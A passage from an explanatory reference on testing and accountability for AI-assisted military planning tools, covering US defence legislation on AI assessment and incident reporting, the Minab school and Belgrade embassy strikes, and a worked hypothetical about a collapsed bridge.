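Average viability rises by six percentage points, but river crossings have become much worse. The database gives the slope of a bank in degrees, and the new model reads the figure as a percentage. It takes a 30-degree bank for a 30 percent slope, which is only about 17 degrees, so the tool sends trucks up banks they can't climb. Few other missions depend on that figure, so a release note that reported only the bottom row would not show the decline in river crossings.

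The average also depends on the mix of missions. If half of a brigade's missions were river crossings, the same update would lower its viability rate from 85 to 75 percent.

Twenty scenarios are not many, so the drop could be bad luck. Suppose the new version fails six crossings that the old one handled and fixes neither of the two that the old one failed. If the update were equally likely to break a scenario or fix it, all six changes would be for the worse 1 time in 64. Testers who check ten types of mission, each with six changes, would find at least one such result by luck about 15 percent of the time. They should run a fresh set of crossings before concluding that the new version is worse, and hold the update back from river brigades in the meantime.

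A sensible release rule would set a minimum score for each type of mission as well as for the average. If the new version falls short on river crossings, the programme owner can delay the release until it is fixed, or release it for other missions and keep the old version for river crossings. In the second case, the tool has to block the new version for river crossings, because a tired officer may not remember which version to open.

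### What American law requires, and what Congress may add

The Pentagon issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, in December 2024. A year later, Congress used Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law on US defence policy, to order a standard framework for assessing AI models. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a team under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must write the framework by 1 June 2027, covering performance, documentation, test procedures, ethical principles and security. The Secretary of Defense must then use it to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028.

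A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations, planning or other departmental work, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with 20,000 users, easily meets the user threshold. If 12 officers in each of 30 brigades used the river-crossing tool, it would have 360 users and would not need the compulsory assessment, even though its plans would affect tens of thousands of soldiers. Systems used only for research and testing are also exempt, as a testbed like COA-GPT would be until someone deployed it.

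The section requires the framework to set time periods for validating models, but does not itself require a new test after an update. It also focuses on models, although a planning tool can combine an excellent model with a wrong bank record. The organisations that the Secretary must name by January 2027 to lead on particular uses of AI could set stricter standards for planning. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before the framework is ready, which makes sense because headquarters are already using these systems.

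Section 1513 of the same act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework against data poisoning, tampering and accidental leaks, and then make it binding on contractors through its procurement rules, according to *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The section sets no date for this. Crowell & Moring compare it with the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which began with a law for fiscal 2020 and became final only in late 2025.

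The fiscal 2027 bill would go further. A subcommittee draft from May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, contains a programme for reporting AI incidents. Incidents would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits and a serious loss of performance in realistic conditions, as well as near misses. If the engineer noticed the misread slope at 23:00 and the brigade crossed elsewhere, the event would probably still count, because the fault could have led to serious harm.

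An official chosen by the Secretary would sort the reports by whether they need a local, programme-level or department-wide response. A department-wide problem would require a written correction plan and proof that any fixes were in place before operational use continued. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without punishment. Wiley Rein, another law firm, points out in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that this protection may be weaker than it looks, because it rules out retaliation only "on the basis of that report alone".

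Another part of the draft, also numbered 1513, would require the Pentagon to update its policy on AI that influences decisions about the use of force, and it specifically names systems for operational planning. The new policy would have to include procedures for fielding a tool quickly after a material change to its software, model or data. This requirement comes closer to addressing the misread slope than anything in the 2026 act.

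None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. MeriTalk reported that the House committee approved the bill in June with the incident programme in it. The full House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that leaders of the House and Senate committees were still negotiating a final text after Thanksgiving. They could still rewrite or drop the programme. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, partly because the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January.

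### Who signs for the tool

These laws and proposals give duties to people at very different distances from the river:

| Source | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1533, fiscal 2026 (law) | Secretary of Defense | Assess every major AI system |
| Section 1513, fiscal 2026 (law) | Contractors, once the rules exist | Protect the AI they develop, deploy, store or host |
| Incident programme, fiscal 2027 (draft) | An official chosen by the Secretary | Receive and sort reports, and coordinate repairs |
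| CSET's 2025 proposal | A responsible-AI officer in each unit | Record faults and user mistakes, and report them upwards |
| JSP 936 (UK policy) | A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major defence organisation | Oversee how the organisation applies the policy |

The British and American officers have nearly the same title but very different jobs. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, places its officer near the top of an organisation. CSET's officer would serve in the unit and work much like the safety officers who already report accidents. In the brigade, this officer would pass on the warning that the new version misjudges river banks and tell the programme owner when a plan goes wrong.

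In practice, the job may go to a busy captain as an extra duty. The captain may also have to report a mistake by the commander who writes their performance review, so the job needs a reporting line that bypasses the commander.

Neither Section 1533 nor the draft incident programme requires anyone to sign a statement that a particular version of a planning tool is fit for planning river crossings. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain weapons, but it does not cover planning tools. An army could require a short release statement for each version. The vendor would sign the list of changes, the chief tester would sign the results for each type of mission, and the programme owner would sign the decision to release the tool and the limits on its use. The tester should not work for the programme owner, who is usually under pressure to deliver on time.

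### What a contract can demand of a vendor

A contract works best for things that the vendor controls and the army can measure. The army could demand 30 days' notice of any model change, the ability to restore the previous version within an hour, complete logs in a format its staff can read, and a minimum score for each type of mission. It could also require the vendor to disclose a known fault within two days, even if no customer has noticed it.

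A vendor can promise that the tool will show how old a riverbank record is and will not make up a slope if the record lacks one. It can't guarantee a good plan if the record is false, and no sensible vendor would guarantee that the brigade gets across the river, because that also depends on the enemy, the rain and the commander.

Vendors often rent their language model from another company, which may change or withdraw it. The contract should require the vendor to name the model and say how long its maker will support it. The army also has to pay for repairs, because a duty to fix faults means little without money to fix them. The Army War College's licences for Donovan, for example, came without money for improvements.

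Testers may also need to read the scoring code, and whether they can depends on who has rights to it. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House and Senate bills would both make "government purpose rights" the default. These rights let the government use software and technical data for its own purposes and share them with other contractors working for it. The Senate's version covers only noncommercial products and services, so a planning tool sold as a commercial product might stay closed to outside testers. Field also lists a proposal that would stop vendors from training commercial models on government data, so a brigade's plans could not end up in a product sold to others.

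### When testing costs lives

Programme owners can object, sometimes correctly, that all these duties slow fielding and that soldiers die while paperwork holds up a better tool. Suppose a tool would save two soldiers a month in a war, but there is a 20 percent chance that it contains a fault that would kill 30. A test that catches 60 percent of such faults would save 3.6 lives on average (0.2 × 0.6 × 30). Since each month of delay would lose two lives, the army should wait for the test only if it takes less than about 1.8 months. A six-month test would lose 12 lives through delay, while a one-week test would lose about half a life.

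The argument for fielding the tool quickly depends on how many soldiers it would save, and an army can't estimate this without comparing staffs that use the tool with staffs that don't. The long tests are best done in peacetime, when a delay leads to far fewer deaths than it would in war.

Congress wants to field AI quickly while keeping safeguards that can slow it down. The House draft sets a goal of putting new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, while still following the rules on testing. Thirty days is enough to run 300 simulated crossings and have officers judge the plans, but probably not enough for a full comparison with human staffs. Those writing the procurement rules under Section 1513 of the 2026 act must also weigh the benefits of each security requirement against how much it would slow development.

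Wiley Rein also worries that the incident programme may make vendors hesitate to show the government unfinished models if people then have to report every weakness. That would be a loss, because faults are cheapest to fix early. The programme could avoid some of that loss by treating faults in a prototype as test results and saving formal reports for tools that are close to use.

Waiting for perfect tests would also mean missing the faults that appear only in use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit Maven's rapid improvement to operators, software engineers and evaluators working side by side, and they want to introduce new tools step by step in exercises and real operations. The river-crossing tool could start as a second opinion, which the staff opens only after drafting its own plan. A later update that only changes the colour of the arrows on the map can go out the same day, but a new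 language model should go through the river-crossing tests again first.

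## Dividing accountability when a plan fails

When a plan fails, an inquiry usually finds several people or organisations that could have prevented it. For example, a mapping agency may have kept the wrong record, a programme owner chosen what the screen would show, a staff officer checked the plan and a commander approved it. An army can hold the commander alone accountable, name one person to be accountable for each use of the tool, hold each party accountable for the part it controlled, or treat the failure as the institution's.

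### The commander alone

American and Australian doctrine already come close to this, and it has practical advantages. Investigators know at once whom to question, and commanders who will have to answer for a wrong record have good reason to ask how old it is before they approve a plan.

The strongest objection is that a commander can't fix most faults in the software. Suppose 30 brigades use the same tool, and a fault gives each one a 2 percent chance of a serious failure every month. The army can expect about seven failures a year (0.02 × 30 × 12 = 7.2). If it only dismisses the commander after each failure, it can expect about seven more the next year, because the new commanders will use the same tool. The people who could fix the fault will also have learned that someone else gets blamed for it.

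The officials who buy software and the officers who use it in war often report up separate chains, which may meet only near the top of the Pentagon. That weakens one defence that could be made of the rule, which is that programme owners have superiors too, so somebody in authority also answers for the tool.

### One named person for each use

An army could extend Rosen and Anderson-Samways' proposed rule for AI-supported engagements to planning by putting one officer's name on each plan before the order goes out. That officer would know that nobody else would check the plan, which removes a common reason for not checking it.

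A person named as accountable for a plan may be blamed for its failure without having had much power over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its designers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators believed the valve was shut because a light in the control room showed only whether it had received the signal to close. Elish argues that accounts of the accident put too much weight on the operators' mistakes and too little on the design of the control room.

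An officer whose name is on a river-crossing plan could end up in the same position. The officer can ask questions and refuse to sign, but can't change the terrain database or the screen. The readable logs and training that Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want would help the officer find a fault, but would not give control over the data. Naming someone as accountable is therefore fair only if that person has time to check the plan, can see where the figures came from and can stop the plan.

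### Each role for its own part

This allocation matches accountability to knowledge and control more closely than the other three. The engineer is accountable for the bridging time, the mapping agency for its records, and the programme owner for the screen.

It is also the hardest to apply, because of what the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Unlike in a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves blame, several people may deserve it, but outsiders can't work out who they are.

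The strongest objection to this allocation is that some failures occur because a necessary task was assigned to no one. For example, an engineer might survey a bridge and file the result, and the mapping agency might update its database from the surveys it receives, but nobody is responsible for sending the agency the engineer's survey. The tool will still have the wrong figure, even though the engineer and the agency both did their jobs correctly.

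Thompson rejected two other answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, and argued for judging officials by what each contributed. An inquiry that follows him doesn't have to divide blame into shares that add up to 100 percent. If either of two officers could have prevented a failure by asking one question, each is fully accountable for not asking it.

### The institution as a whole

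Some causes of a plan's failure are outside the control of any single role in a headquarters. An army decides how many analysts keep its databases current, how much money goes to repairs and how short the deadlines are. It can also do things that no officer can, such as compensating families or changing the software in every brigade at once.

An institution can accept responsibility without anyone having to explain a decision or change anything. It also holds most of the evidence and often investigates itself, so the people who made the decisions may never have to appear before an inquiry.

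### The school in Minab

Two cases show how these allocations work in practice. Both concern target selection, not the generation of courses of action, but they are relevant because in each, people acted on an old record that had passed through several offices.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 182.

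In *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (The New York Times, 11 March), Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported the military inquiry's preliminary findings about old data, citing people who knew about the inquiry. The school building had once belonged to the adjacent naval base, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards use. A fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, still labelled the building as a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, produced the strike coordinates from that data. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against recent imagery from another agency. The inquiry had not yet established who failed to do so. According to Michigan Public (2026), the formal investigation that followed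 was to include interviews with everyone from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike.

If the matter had ended there, the officers who produced the coordinates would have been the obvious people to punish and a good example of Elish's crumple zone.

Reports in July moved attention to senior commanders. Anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts that records on Iran needed rechecking, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones like the school for later. An analyst had noticed that the site seemed to have changed, but the note was in a separate intelligence tool and never reached the database used for the strike list,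 according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. US officials have neither confirmed nor denied the CNN sources' claims.

If they are right, the commanders have much more to explain. In the March version, the commanders relied on a label they may have had no reason to doubt, but in the July version they had been told that many labels were old. An alert about age doesn't identify a school, and a commander who sees the same alert on hundreds of records can't tell which are wrong, but can easily work out that some probably are. Suppose 600 records carry the alert and only one in a hundred is wrong. The chance that all 600 are right is then about 0.2 percent (0.99⁶⁰⁰), so approving the whole list unchecked means accepting that at least one strike will almost certainly hit the wrong target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026),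 which rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake", calls for investigators to consider whether those responsible acted deliberately or recklessly, which could make the strike a war crime.

AI's role is disputed. In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports a similar view from former military officials, who thought the compound had probably been on a target list built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. A Bloomberg investigation in September, relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, gave AI a larger role. It found that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied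 that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir built new tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. None of them describes software deciding by itself to attack a school. Bloomberg's sources say people expected the software to make a check that it did not make, which could have happened alongside an ordinary human mistake in the original record. Accountability depends mainly on why they expected the check. The programme owner has to explain that expectation if Maven's training material included a promise that the software would flag old records, while Central Command has to explain it if the staff simply assumed so.

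Two legal writers warn against treating human and software failures separately. Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that blaming "human error" overlooks the systems that may have shaped what the last person saw. Marta Bo says in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that planners can set such systems to flag the age of their data. She argues that if the military did use one with old data, failing to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

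The Pentagon has published very little. A general from outside Central Command gave the command findings in April. In July, Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the command had kept them since then and let only a handful of officers see the interviews, which might have helped others avoid similar mistakes. A US official told Cohen that the command needed more time to look further because the failures went back years. Airwars (2026) notes that, as of June, the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* quoted the Pentagon as saying that the investigation was still going on. The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within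 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon would decide when it was complete. At the start of December 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report, disciplined anyone or offered the families compensation.

All four allocations of accountability have problems when applied to the Minab school strike. Holding Admiral Cooper of Central Command solely accountable would leave the two intelligence systems unconnected. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), an analyst had recorded changes at the site as early as 2019, which was years before Cooper took over.

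Naming one person for each target would have made that person aware that they were accountable for it, but the named officers would also have needed time. US planners had to approve more than 1,000 targets within days. If ten officers had shared 1,000 targets and worked 12 hours a day for three days, they would have had about 22 minutes per target. That might be enough time to compare an old satellite picture with a new one, but it is probably not enough to search for notes in a system that the officer doesn't know about.

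Dividing accountability by role would cover more of the causes, but the analyst who noted the change had arguably done their job, and it's unclear whether anyone was assigned to move such notes into the main database. The target then passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that they were highly confident in the military label throughout, which suggests that their reviews were not independent.

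A list of roles also has to include people who never handled the target. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one after Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts, and no one on the team reviewed the school. In November 2026, Representative Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth that accused him of weakening such safeguards. The National's *Pentagon chief Hegseth says impeachment effort is a 'farce'* (2026) quotes Hegseth calling the attempt "not accountability" but "a political spectacle".

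Only the institution can compensate the families, but in this case the command that carried out the strike also controls the report on it. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Because that finding concerns the state, it does not establish which officers are accountable.

### The embassy in Belgrade

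On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Barnes and colleagues blame the error on outdated maps and poor intelligence work.

George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the error to Congress that July. An officer had the arms agency's street address but no map with the house numbers on that street, so he estimated the position from the numbering on parallel streets. The databases used to check for protected buildings did not contain the embassy's current address, so a search of them found nothing at the target. Reviewers then missed both mistakes.

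Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. At Minab, some of the staff seem to have made a similar assumption about Maven. When enough people are involved, each reviewer has a reason to think that the checking was done at another stage.

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer over the targeting error and reprimanded six others, some of them managers. The bomber's crew, who were the nearest operators, did not lose their jobs, so Belgrade is not a simple case of a moral crumple zone. The penalties went to people who had controlled part of the process. But Tenet also told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our workforce has been spread thin", and mid-level officers do not decide how many people an agency employs. The United States answered for the institution's part by paying $4.5 million to the victims and their families, and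 later $28 million for the damage to the building.

Nearly 27 years later, an outdated record again appears to have led to an American strike on the wrong building. This suggests that dismissing and reprimanding people is not enough to keep a database up to date. It doesn't prove that the penalties had no effect, because nobody can count the mistaken strikes that better records prevented.

### The bridge rated at 70 tonnes

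In another version of the brigade scenario, the commander chooses Site C. The road to it crosses an old canal bridge, listed in the tool's terrain data as able to bear 70 tonnes. Flood damage has since reduced that to 40 tonnes. The bridging company's 30-tonne trucks and the first battalion's light vehicles cross safely. At 05:10 the second battalion's leading tank, which weighs 65 tonnes, breaks through the bridge. Two soldiers die, and the rest of the battalion reaches the far bank nine hours late.

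The operations officer signed the feasibility check, so his is the first name that investigators come across. The other records give a fuller picture:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The tool's log | The rating of 70 tonnes that it retrieved at 21:52, with a survey date six years in the past |
| Record of settings | The programme owner's decision to hide survey dates, which made room for a larger map |
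| Engineer officer's files | A survey from three weeks ago, with a rating of 40 tonnes |
| Message log | The operations officer's question to the engineer at 22:15, which asks about the river banks but not the road |
| Feasibility check | The operations officer's signature at 22:50, with the tool as the only source for the route |
| Order | The commander's approval at 23:10 and the same route over the canal |

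Investigators can rerun the tool on the data in its log. They should do this several times, because a language model may answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the tool recommends Site C in all ten runs with the 70-tonne rating, and in none when they change the rating to 40. In that case the model and the rules worked, and the wrong rating led to the bad plan. If the tool still sent tanks over a 40-tonne bridge, the software would also have a fault.

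The investigators can also test whether hiding the date mattered by giving the plan to 40 officers from other brigades. Half see the original screen, and half see a version that adds the age of the rating. If 3 of the 20 officers with the original screen ask the engineer about the bridge and 14 of the other 20 do, the missing date removed a warning that most officers would have acted on.

Given those results, the programme owner has a great deal to explain. The tool had the survey date, but the owner chose not to show it to any brigade. The mapping agency supplied the date, and nobody had told it about the flood, but it should still explain why it went six years without a plan to resurvey the bridge.

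The engineer officer had the right figure for three weeks. She has a partial defence, since the message log shows that nobody asked about the road. But a running estimate is of little use if the engineer keeps it to herself, and the whole staff needs to know when a bridge can no longer bear a tank. Her defence would be stronger if she had tried to enter the survey in the tool and found that she couldn't.

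The operations officer could not have seen the date, but he could have taken a minute to ask the engineer, who worked in the same tent. He is accountable for signing a check that only repeated the tool's own figure. If the inquiry also blamed him for the figure itself, it would be using him as a moral crumple zone. Of the 20 officers with the same screen, 17 didn't ask either, which suggests that changing the screen would prevent more failures than punishing him. But his check isn't adequate just because other officers made the same mistake.

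The commander has to explain the whole failure, including tasks that were assigned to nobody. Nobody in the brigade was responsible for getting the engineer's surveys into the tool, and the commander could have assigned that task. Whether the commander also deserves blame depends partly on the brigade's standing orders. If they required the engineer to sign for every bridge on a route, the commander had set up a sensible safeguard and the operations officer skipped it. If they let one officer check the tool's output against itself, the commander had not set up a safeguard.

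The fairest result here combines all four allocations. The commander accounts for the whole failure, and the people in each role answer for the part they controlled. One named officer takes over sending new surveys to the tool's data owner. The army compensates the two families and puts survey dates back on every brigade's screen.

### Who prevents, detects and explains each defect

The table is this reference's synthesis, and no army has adopted it. "Explain" means giving an inquiry the detailed account of the defect in that row, but the commander still explains the failed operation as a whole. One failure can involve several rows, as in the canal bridge case, which involved data, default settings and checking.

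| Defect | Who must prevent it | Who must detect it | Who must explain it | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: the record gives 70 tonnes and the bridge bears 40 | Data owner | Staff officer for that field, here the engineer | Data owner for the entry, programme owner for relying on it | The value that the tool retrieved, its source and its survey date |
| Model: the tool misreads a correct record | Vendor | Testers before release, staff officers in use | Programme owner, with the vendor's evidence | Model version and test results for each type of mission |
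| Default settings: the screen hides the age of a record | Programme owner | Testers, in trials with officers | Programme owner | Who chose each setting, when and why |
| Checking: an officer signs without an independent source | The officer who signs | Executive officer, by sampling the checks | The officer who signs, and whoever set a deadline that left no time | Who checked what, against which source and for how long |
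| Choice: the commander accepts a known risk that the mission doesn't justify | Commander | Staff officers, by objecting before approval | Commander | The options on the screen, the warnings and the commander's reasons |
| Order: the order sends units by a route that the commander did not approve | Operations officer | Units that receive the order | Operations officer, or the programme owner if the tool changed the route | The approved plan and the order as sent, with times |
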